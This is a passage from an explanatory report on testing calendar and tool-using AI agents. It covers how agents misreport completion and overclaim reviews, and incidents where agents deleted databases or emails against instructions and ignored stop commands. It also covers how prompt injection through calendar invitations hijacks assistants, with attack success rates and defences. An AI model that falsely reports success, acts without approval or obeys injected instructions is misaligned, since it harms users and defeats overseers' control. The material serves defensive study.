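Other faults inflate agents' scores. τ-bench's program treated empty replies and badly formatted tool calls as technical problems and dropped those attempts if retries didn't help. Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its 150 airline attempts with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted such attempts as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. The correction made little difference to the strongest models' scores.

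Agents can also see the answers in advance. According to Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline*, its evaluators withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the worked examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test. Keeping the test set private makes this harder, and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, does so for its version of AutomationBench, a benchmark of office workflows.

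State diffs also have a weakness, because an assertion in Agent-Diff has to specify whether a record was added, deleted or updated. If the assertion for Dana's request expects an updated event, an agent that creates a new call and deletes the old one will fail, even if the calendar looks right to Dana. The task writer must also decide whether the extra messages to Sam matter.

### What simulated services leave out

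A copy of a service can match the original only in the respects its developers tested. Wang and colleagues built their simulated tools from recorded calls to the real ones. They tested the copy on 50 recorded Lark calls, half of which had failed, and it succeeded or failed as the real service had on 94% of them. A version built from the documentation alone matched the real outcome on 58%, largely because it rejected valid calls and returned generic errors. An agent tested on that version might learn to work around restrictions that don't exist.

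Pysklo and colleagues deliberately leave notifications out of grading, treating them as internal effects. An agent could therefore move Dana's call with notifications switched off and get full marks, even though Sam wouldn't be told the new time. It could also email every guest twice and still get full marks. A state diff would catch these mistakes only if the copy stored outgoing messages as records.

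Agent-Diff also gives each run its own fresh copy of the calendar, which nobody else can change. This makes the grading fair, because any change must come from the agent. But it means the agent never has to deal with calendar data that has gone out of date because someone else booked a meeting. A duplicate meeting left over from one task also can't confuse the agent in the next.

ThinkingBox also uses a simple simulated user, who cooperates, keeps the same goal throughout and supplies missing facts when asked. Dana might instead change the plan halfway through, answer only half of a question or approve a proposed change without reading it.

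## Which errors matter most once an agent can write

A benchmark gives the same score of zero to an agent that fails to move Dana's call and to one that deletes the whole series. The first mistake wastes a minute of Dana's time. The second removes every future call from Sam's calendar, and Sam may then book someone else for that hour. To compare such errors, we have to look at their effects after the run ends.

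### Four tests of an error's weight

*From Interaction to Impact* (2024) sorts the effects of actions in mobile apps into ten categories. Several of them concern how hard an action is to reverse, whom it affects, whether the user can verify it and what happens if someone repeats it. For a calendar, they suggest four questions:

- Can someone undo it? The answer may depend on timing, as in messaging apps that let a sender retract a message only within two minutes.
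- Do other people see it? If they do, they may act on it before anyone corrects it.
- Is it obvious? A silent failure, such as a wrong meeting time, produces no error message.
- Does it repeat? A wrong hour in one event affects one day. In a recurrence rule it affects every week.

When trained annotators labelled recorded actions for *From Interaction to Impact*, the first two agreed on whether repeating an action mattered in 95.8% of cases, but on how reversible the action was in only 55.5%. Two developers might therefore label the same calendar tool differently.

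### Skipped, ignored and invented results

Some errors occur before an agent writes anything. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, measured them with 1,000 single questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value that differed from the one the model had probably learned in training. An answer with the old value showed that the model hadn't used the result. The other 250 questions needed no tool. These are the results for 19 models:

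| Error | What the model does | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped call | Answers without calling the tool | 19.3% | 11.8–28.5% |
| Ignored result | Calls the tool but doesn't use what it returned | 4.8% | 0.7–30.4% |
| Invented result | Adds details that the tool didn't return | 0.9% | 0.1–2.4% |
| Unnecessary call | Calls a tool for a question that needs none | | 0–1.6% for 17 models, 77.7% and 98.4% for two |

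The best model, Grok-4.3, avoided the first three errors on 86.3% of the questions that needed a tool. Skipping the call was the most common error for nearly every model. Models ignored tool results most often in finance, perhaps because they had learned plausible share prices that competed with the tool's answer. A calendar agent won't have learned Sam's schedule for Tuesday, but it may assume, for example, that people are usually free at 9:00.

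In *ToolFailBench*, the two models that called tools almost regardless of the question were both versions of Llama 3.1. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size as the larger Llama model, made no unnecessary calls. The benchmark's tools only looked things up, so the unnecessary calls did no damage. The results don't show whether the same models would make unnecessary writes.

### The same errors with and without write access

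The table applies the four tests to these errors and to three others. The last four columns assume that the agent can write.

| Error | Agent that only reads | Can someone undo it? | Do others see it? | Is it obvious? | Does it repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped call: the agent never checks when Sam is busy | Dana gets a guess | Yes, but Sam has had an invitation | Yes | Only when someone notices the clash | Every week, if the call is a series |
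| Ignored result: the search shows that Sam is busy, and the agent books anyway | Dana gets a wrong answer | Yes, as above | Yes | Only to someone who compares the search with the booking | As above |
| Invented result: the agent makes up Sam's address | Dana gets a wrong address | Not if a stranger has read the invitation | Yes, possibly a stranger | Perhaps, if the email bounces | With every update to the event |
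| Wrong argument: the agent edits the series instead of one call | A search returns the wrong event | Mostly, if the program saved the old values | Yes | No, the service confirms the change | Every week |
| Extra write: the agent declines a meeting without being asked | Can't happen | Only if the organiser hasn't acted on the reply | Yes | Only if the agent mentions it | If the agent does the same for other conflicts |
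| False report: the agent says it moved the call when it didn't | The agent says it checked a calendar when it didn't | The agent can correct it, but Dana may already have relied on it | If Dana passes it on | No | If Dana passes it on |

A wrong answer from a read-only agent may be as hard to notice as a wrong change to the calendar, and Dana may move the call by hand because of it. Read-only access therefore limits the damage but doesn't prevent all of it.

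When an agent can change calendars, wrong arguments and extra writes are usually the worst of these errors. They affect other people immediately, and the calendar service confirms them just as it confirms correct changes. A false report doesn't change the calendar, but it can delay the repair of other errors until a deleted event can't be recovered or another group has booked the room.

Users also seem to expect more severe errors to be harder to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate scenarios covering 23 kinds of failure. Across these kinds, perceived severity and expected ease of noticing had a rank correlation of −0.61. Acting without asking first was among the failures that seemed both severe and hard to notice, while asking for unnecessary permission was among the least severe. Many of the ratings came from people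 who hadn't experienced the failure, so they partly reflect what users fear.

Bad data can also make an agent more likely to write. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) replaced one tool result in each of 53 simulated shop tasks and measured how this changed the next action of Qwen3-8B, a small model. An error message was easy to distinguish from a normal result in every task, but false values in an otherwise valid record were much harder to detect. Some of these false values made the model more likely to change data instead of looking again.

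### The SABER study

In *SABER*, an Amazon study, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether all of an agent's steps contribute equally to failure. They analysed runs by three models on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Only 14–18% of the steps were writes.

They compared the number of writes and reads in each run with the numbers in a successful reference run. A logistic regression then estimated how each difference was related to success:

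```
write distance = |writes in this run − writes in the reference run|
read distance  = |reads in this run − reads in the reference run|

log(odds of success) = a + b × write distance + c × read distance
```

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each extra or missing write multiplies these odds by e^b, the odds ratio for writes. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

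| Model | Airline, writes | Airline, reads | Shop, writes | Shop, reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

Each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by 87–96% on airline tasks and by 55–92% on shop tasks. (The paper's abstract swaps the two domains.) Each extra or missing read cut the odds by 1–19%, and three of the six read effects were small enough to be due to chance.

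Suppose GPT-5 has an 80% chance of completing an airline task when its numbers of reads and writes match the reference run. Its odds of success are then 4 (0.8 / 0.2). One extra write multiplies those odds by 0.13, which gives 0.52, or a 34% chance of success (0.52 / 1.52). The odds fall by 87%, but the chance of success falls by less. One extra read multiplies the original odds by 0.96, which lowers the chance only to 79%.

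#### The safeguard

Cuadron and colleagues then built a safeguard that acts mainly before writes. It needs no training and uses a second model alongside the agent:

1. The second model checks whether the agent's next call is a write. Reads go ahead without interruption.
2. Before a write, the agent receives a short reminder of the rules and the tool's restrictions, because models tend to lose track of instructions in a long context.
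3. The second model describes the proposed write in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. If the user objects, the agent revises its plan.
4. Since these exchanges lengthen the conversation, the program summarises older parts and brings back only those relevant to the user's latest message.

For Dana, the question might be, "Move tomorrow's call with Sam to Wednesday 28 October at 9:00 New York time, and email Sam?" If about one step in six is a write, Dana would answer about one such question every six steps.

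These are the success rates, in per cent, without and with the safeguard, averaged over three runs. Qwen3-Thinking used another version of Qwen3 as its second model, and the other two models filled both roles themselves.

| Tasks | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3 → 63.3 | 45.3 → 62.6 | 51.3 → 56.0 |
| Shop, original | 64.3 → 71.6 | 77.1 → 76.5 | 73.3 → 78.3 |
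| Airline, corrected | 58.5 → 78.2 | 78.9 → 82.0 | 72.1 → 80.3 |
| Shop, corrected | 66.9 → 77.7 | 81.4 → 83.0 | 82.3 → 81.0 |

The safeguard helped in ten of the twelve comparisons, and Qwen3-Thinking gained most consistently. On the corrected airline tasks, that model's success rate rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with the reminder alone, 68.7% with confirmation alone, and 78.7% with both. On the corrected shop tasks, its success rate was above 80% with either one alone but only 77.7% with both, so combining them doesn't always increase the gain.

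#### The corrected tasks

The same study produced the corrected versions, called τ-Bench Verified. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors in the original tasks had limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. One answer key required the agent to exchange a product for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. Another required it to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the airline's policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation, and the customer wanted neither. An agent that followed the policy would have failed for leaving out a write.

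The customer's instructions were also too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. They lacked a detail that the grading depended on, such as which of two credit cards to charge. Correcting the airline tasks raised GPT-5's score more than adding the safeguard did. Without the safeguard, its score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, and the safeguard then added 3.1 points.

### How much of the result comes from the grading

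Cuadron and colleagues conclude that failures stem mainly from errors in writes. Part of the association between write errors and failure arises because τ-bench grades the final data. An extra or missing refund makes that data wrong, so it fails the task almost by definition, while an extra search can't change the data. If an agent added one needless call to half of its runs, choosing a read or a write at random, the regression would link only the writes to failure, even though the agent was equally careless with both.

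The odds ratios therefore measure how much an extra or missing write matters under this grading, not how careless agents are with writes. Dana would probably grade an unwanted cancellation just as harshly.

The regression also counts tool calls but doesn't account for their contents. An agent that moves the call with the wrong Sam makes one write, as the reference run does, so its write distance is zero even though it fails. The measure therefore misses wrong arguments, one of the most common errors in the Agent-Diff tests. An agent that searches Monday's calendar instead of Tuesday's also has a read distance of zero, and its mistake may appear in the figures only as the bad write that follows.

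Grading the final data can also make skipped checks look harmless. If an agent books Sam without checking Sam's availability, and Sam happens to be free, the calendar is correct and the run passes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues, who looked for such cases among successful τ-bench runs. They found that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes broke the required procedure in some way, for example by bypassing a policy check.

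Some grading misses harmful writes instead. *UndoBench* (2026) distinguishes the request that an agent sends, the change that the service stores and the result that the user wanted. If a benchmark checks only the agent's final answer, an agent that blindly repeats a completed write may pass, while one that stops safely may fail. Such a benchmark could penalize extra writes little more than extra reads.

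The safeguard is better evidence than the regression because it changed what the agents did. But Cuadron and colleagues didn't test the same reminders before reads or at random steps, so the gains could come partly from reminding the agent of the rules at any point. Each question to the simulated customer also gave the agent a chance to find out that it had misunderstood the request.

The four tests support checking writes more strongly than the odds ratios do. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) also separates reads from writes, in order to save work. A weaker model carries out reads on its own, and a stronger one reviews the progress so far before any write. The program can delete a wrong read from the history, but only if the stronger model detects the error. A check before moving Dana's call should therefore cover the searches behind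 it, including which Sam they found.

### False reports of completion

Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 45% of the failed airline runs and about 47% of the failed shop runs, the agent falsely told the customer that it had completed the task. These false claims occurred in about one in ten of all runs. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to infer that the action must have worked instead of checking.

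In the phone-support tasks, only 3% of failures came with a false claim. The simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged such claims, although these tasks differed in other ways too. Dana can also check the calendar, but has little reason to after getting a message that the call has moved.

Advani found more false reports on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps where agents record success or failure in a database. Agents had recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. The models were older, including GPT-4o, and Advani left out two types of agent that always recorded success. Agents that falsely reported success had often read a lot of data without changing any.

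Language models are poor at catching false reports of success. Advani tested several as judges on runs from τ²-bench. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge would rank them correctly less than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. When each method could flag 10% of runs for review, a simple program trained on word patterns caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Half of the program's alarms were false. On a calendar, fetching the event again is a more direct test than analysing the wording of the agent's message.

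Agents also make false claims when a tool has visibly failed. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which, for example, an attachment was missing or a search had timed out. The models claimed success in 22.8% of their responses. An instruction to be open about failures cut this to 9.3%, and requiring separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action cut it to 0.8%. None of the tasks had a working tool, so the study did not test whether the format also makes agents report failure when they have succeeded.

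Pressure in the request seemed to matter a great deal. For the three models in the main comparison, the rate was close to zero with neutral wording and 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers. Asking "Is Sam free on Wednesday? Just say yes or no" may therefore be riskier than asking "What did you find?" But the two kinds of request came with different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

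An agent can also write successfully to the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". Every tool call had worked, but the agent had put the changes on a new branch in the main repository, while the request under review used a branch in someone else's copy. Of the unfaithful claims in the study, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. A calendar agent could make a similar mistake by putting a team meeting on Dana's private calendar, where the team can't see it.

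Reading tasks produce false reports too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. A calendar agent might similarly check five of eight guests and report that everyone is free. Dana can still check the calendars before booking if the agent can only read them, but an agent that can write may send all eight invitations itself.

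### Damage in real accounts

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and analysed the effects in 207 of them. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved damage that nobody could fully reverse. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. Most users (83%) noticed at once, but 10% noticed only later. People are less likely to publish a report about a file they restored in seconds, so the 40% figure probably overstates how often the damage is permanent.

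In a widely publicized case from July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026).

A case from February 2026 is closer to calendar work. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email and told it not to act without her approval. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent tried to delete emails anyway and ignored repeated commands to stop, so Yue had to shut it down on the computer running it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's later message to Yue, which said it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". The public account is based on Yue's posts, including that message,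 and a model's description of its own actions isn't independent evidence.

In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox, she explained, was so large that the program had to compact the context, replacing older text with a shorter version, and her instruction to wait for approval was lost. If she is right, the test inbox could not have revealed the fault, because it was too small to trigger compaction. A calendar agent that works well on one week of meetings could fail in the same way when someone asks it to reorganise a year.

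Yue could at least look for her emails in the trash and the archive, but Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had fewer ways to undo his agent's error. He had been using OpenClaw to compile a daily news digest, then gave it access to Apple's iMessage. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and messaged random contacts. The error was obvious within moments, but by then the agent had repeated it hundreds of times and other people had received the messages.

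## Instructions hidden in invitations and messages

Chris Boyd's agent sent those 500 messages by accident, but someone could cause a similar error on purpose by hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. This is called prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions in an outsider's text that it was only meant to read as data.

Outsiders can easily put text on someone's calendar because an invitation can appear there before the recipient accepts it. Google Calendar users can choose to see invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have responded by email. Nassi, Cohen and Yair point out in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) that many people never change the default. Google warns that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. The setting also doesn't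 block invitations from a colleague or former friend, and some attacks are most useful to people who already know the victim.

Suppose a stranger invites Dana to something next Tuesday, and Dana asks the agent what is on that day. The observation might contain these two records:

```
title: "Dana / Sam"                  organiser: dana@example.com
title: (text that a stranger wrote)  organiser: someone@example.net
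```

Both titles enter the context as ordinary tokens, alongside Dana's question. The program can mark the whole observation as tool output, and developers train models to give such text less authority than the user's words. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the stranger's title, but no fixed rule in the model prevents that title from influencing the next tool call.

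### Private data, strangers' text and outward actions

The possible harm depends on what else the agent can read and do. If it can't act outside the conversation, a hidden instruction can at worst make it give Dana a false or abusive answer. If it can act but sees nothing private, it has little to leak. An agent that can do both and also reads strangers' text could send Dana's private data to the stranger who wrote the instruction.

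Anthropic warns in its system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1 that any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed to hidden instructions. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

A calendar agent can have all three abilities even if its developer gives it no email tool. When the agent creates an event with guests, the calendar service sends them the title and description, so `create_event` can carry information out of the account.

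### The study of Google's Gemini assistants

In early 2025, Nassi and colleagues tested hidden instructions on Google's Gemini assistants, using their own accounts. In most of the demonstrations, they put the instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. The user then asked Gemini an ordinary question about upcoming events, which brought the title into the model's context.

They describe 14 scenarios in five classes:

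| Class | What the hidden text affects | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Abusive replies, spam, phishing links |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Information that Gemini saves for later conversations | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | The calendar's own tools | Deleted or added events |
| Automatic agent invocation | Another part of Gemini, such as its control of home devices | Lights or a boiler switched on, windows opened |
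| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on an Android phone | A downloaded file, the user's location, live video of the user, stolen meeting titles, stolen email subjects, a self-spreading attack |

In the calendar scenario, the user asked Gemini to read out the week's events, and Gemini then deleted one of them at random. The evidence is more direct for some of the 14 scenarios than for others. Nassi and colleagues didn't repeat the memory attack because another researcher had already demonstrated it, and they present the self-spreading attack as an extension of the email theft.

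Gemini's existing safeguard did not prevent such attacks. It divided work among specialist agents, kept their contexts separate and let only a central model start them, much as the supervisor does in *ScheduleMe*. But the calendar agent had to pass its results to the central model, and those results included the hostile title.

#### How they rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues combined each scenario's impact with its likelihood. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for conditions that make an attack easier. The calculation for deleting events was:

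```
equipment         3   (an ordinary laptop)
expertise         2   (a computing graduate)
opportunity       3   (any time)
knowledge         2   (the victim's email address)
preparation       3   (less than a day)
user interaction  2   (a common request)

likelihood = 15 / 6 = 2.5
```

A score of 2.4 or higher counted as "very likely". The paper rated the impact of deleting a meeting as minor because the user can reschedule it, so the overall risk was medium. It rated live video, opened windows, email theft and the self-spreading attack as critical. In all, 10 of the 14 risks (71%) were high or worse, although the paper's abstract gives 73%.

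The medium rating for deleted events seems too low for a shared calendar. The impact scale covers harm to the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy, but not harm to anyone else. If Gemini deletes a meeting that the user organises, the guests may receive a cancellation and make other plans.

#### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. In its full statement, which the researchers published on the study's website, Google says it now requires approval for more of the risky actions that involve users' data, devices or several apps. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to filter out malicious instructions. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held, but gave no success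 rates. Google called the attacks "theoretical", although Nassi and colleagues had recorded them working in the real product.

Nassi and colleagues estimated that a similar but broader set of defences would lower the likelihood score from 2.5 to 7/6 (1.17) and leave no risk above medium. They based this on what an attacker would then need rather than on new attacks. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the attack still required only a computing graduate, not an AI expert, the score would be 8/6 (1.33), which would move the attacks from "unlikely" to "moderately likely" and raise the risk of email theft from medium to high.

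### How often attacks succeed now

Debenedetti and colleagues created AgentDojo (2024), an early benchmark for prompt injection. Its tasks involve a simulated office with email, files and a calendar, as well as banking, travel and chat. The benchmark hides instructions in the tools' results and records whether the agent finishes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. Its results for 2024 models are now mainly of historical interest. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so these tests could no longer measure much further progress.

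Newer tests use stronger attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, whose benchmark draws on attacks from such events. The version in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they tended to work on several models. The figures show how often an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts:

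| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 0.0% when it used tools and 4.1% when it operated a screen, so a calendar agent that clicks through a website may be easier to attack than one that calls `update_event`.

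Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security products, covers several of the strongest models of late 2026. It hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The results are labelled k=5, which suggests five attempts per test case. These are the success rates, with PromptArmor's 95% margins of error.

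| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The error margins for neighbouring models at the top overlap, so their exact order means little. The choice of attacks affects the results more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. PromptArmor's figure for the same model is almost nine times as high.

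Even figures from a single benchmark can change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan test. The figure was later 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to Anthropic's report, although other parts of the test had also changed.

#### Why the number of attempts matters

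A stranger can send a second invitation as easily as the first. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model that allow a comparison:

| Attempts | Reported success rate | If attempts were independent |
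|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The reported rate rises steeply with more attempts, but at 100 attempts it is well below the rate expected if each attempt were independent, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

Sending one invitation to many people has a similar effect. For illustration, if an attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, an attacker who invited 10,000 users would expect ten successes, though actual rates would vary by user and product. A success rate that seems negligible to Dana may still be worthwhile for the attacker.

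Attackers can also adapt. For one test in the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each:

| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts, without filters | With filters | Scenarios broken at least once, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
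| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

These conditions are much harsher than those a calendar agent would normally face, because the attacker had practised on the test scenarios. A real attacker wouldn't know exactly how Dana's agent works, and 200 strange invitations would attract attention.

Fable 5.1's figure also reflects the product more than the model. When a separate filter flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk, the product can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were on requests handled by the older model, and none worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A developer who tests only the main model could therefore miss the weakest part of the agent.

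### Training and filters

Developers train models to resist injected instructions by exposing them to attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack its other models so that the company can fix their weaknesses before release. This defence doesn't restrict what the agent can do, but attackers can keep looking for wording that the training didn't cover, and developers can't list every possible wording in advance.

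Other defences help the model recognise outside text. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart from the rest of the context. On Dana's calendar, the program could mark every event title written by someone else. This would help the model tell who wrote what, but it could still obey instructions in the marked titles.

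Anthropic uses filters outside the main model to check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. In auto mode, an attack also has to get past the automated check on the agent's tool calls. In a test with 110 browser scenarios and ten attempts at each, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded without these checks, and none succeeded with them. The attacks were developed against an older model, so they were probably weaker than attacks aimed at Fable 5.1 would be.

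A filter can also block harmless text. Meeting descriptions often contain real instructions, such as a request to bring the budget or to reply by Friday. If the filter removes these, Dana may miss something important, but a looser filter lets more attacks through.

### Fixing the plan before reading

The agent loop lets any observation influence the next action. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), removes much of that influence by separating the plan from the text that the agent reads:

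1. One model sees the user's request but no outside text. It writes a short program containing the planned calls.
2. A second model can read outside text, for example to extract a time from an email, but it can't call tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before a sensitive call, it checks whether the developer's rules allow those values to be used that way.

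For Dana's move to Wednesday, the plan might be:

```
event = search_events("Sam", 20 October)
update_event(event.id, start = 28 October, 9:00 New York)
send_email(to = event.attendees, text = "Our call has moved to Wednesday.")
```

A stranger's event title can't add a `delete_event` step, because the plan was complete before the search ran. It could still affect a value that the plan uses. If the stranger's event appeared in the search for "Sam", the program might pick that event and email its attendees. The third step is meant to catch this, for example with a rule that `send_email` may use only addresses from events that Dana organises.

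Models completed fewer of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL than without it, partly because some requests can't be planned until the agent has read something. If Dana says, "Do whatever Sam's email asks", the actions depend on the email. A fixed plan also lacks some of the flexibility that ReAct introduced. If the agent finds next Tuesday's call already in the calendar, it can adapt only if the plan allowed for a clash. Someone must also write the rules, and strict ones will reject legitimate requests.

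According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's FIDES also enforces limits outside the model by controlling where information can flow. For example, such a system could label a meeting title as private and refuse to put it in an invitation to a stranger, regardless of what the model had read.

### Withholding actions after reading

A simpler rule lets the model plan freely until it reads outside text, then restricts what it can do. Nassi and colleagues suggest that once a tool has brought in outside data, the assistant should be blocked from starting other agents or changing its long-term memory, or should have to ask the user first. They also suggest requiring approval for every call to the same agent's tools after the first.

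On a calendar, the rule would apply almost immediately, because Dana's request begins with a search and other people wrote many of the entries a search can return. A strict version would block the update or require approval for nearly every task, and people who approve dozens of harmless calls may stop reading them.

The program can reduce this problem by giving the model less outside text. For example, the agent can use free/busy data to find a slot without reading a stranger's words. A search tool could return only the identifier, time and guest list of a matching event, and leave out the description unless the task needs it. The tool could also hide invitations that Dana hasn't accepted, but then the agent might book over one that she intends to accept.

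Nassi and colleagues also propose working out the agent's actions twice, with and without the outside text, and checking with the user when the results differ. This suits requests that should never change anything, such as reading out the week's events. It is less useful for moving a call, since the agent can't know the event's identifier without reading the calendar. The second run also takes extra time and computing power.

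### Whether training can be enough

Schneier (2025) argues in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* that prompt injection is a fundamental property of current language models. Because the models can't separate trusted commands from untrusted data, he writes, blocking the whole class of attacks would require new science. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

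Others have been more impressed by recent progress. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder reported that no attack on the model worked in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software. According to VentureBeat, as recently as February an attacker with 200 attempts could succeed against Opus 4.6 78.6% of the time when the model operated a screen without safeguards, and 57.1% of the time with them.

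Schneier's claim that models have "no ability" to separate commands from data now looks too strong. A model that resists more than 99% of selected attacks must be telling the two apart somehow. His conclusion that nobody can block every attack still fits the evidence, because new attacks keep succeeding more often than old ones. Anthropic adds filters and a check on outgoing calls instead of relying on the model alone.

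How reliably the model must resist hidden instructions depends on what the agent can do. If the agent can only read Dana's calendar and answer Dana, a rare successful attack produces a bad answer, and better training may be enough protection. If it can also send invitations, one successful attack can leak information that Dana can't take back. The surrounding program should then enforce a limit that holds even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. The developer still has to choose the right limit, since a rule that stops the agent from writing to strangers would not stop it from deleting Dana's call with Sam.

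## Learning the user's preferences and negotiating with other people's agents

An agent that resists every hidden instruction can still make choices that Dana dislikes. If a budget review and a client call both fall on Thursday at 14:00, Dana's calendar shows the clash but not which meeting matters more. The agent has to infer Dana's priorities, usually from Dana's earlier choices. To reschedule the less important meeting, it may then have to bargain with another person's agent.

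### Choosing between clashing events

*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces CalConflictBench, a benchmark that tests how well agents learn such priorities. It has year-long calendars for ten invented people in two organisations. For each person, the agent must resolve 104 clashes in sequence, each time accepting one of up to five events and declining the rest. The agent sees an organisation chart and up to 20 of the person's earlier decisions, but not the rules that determine the right choice.

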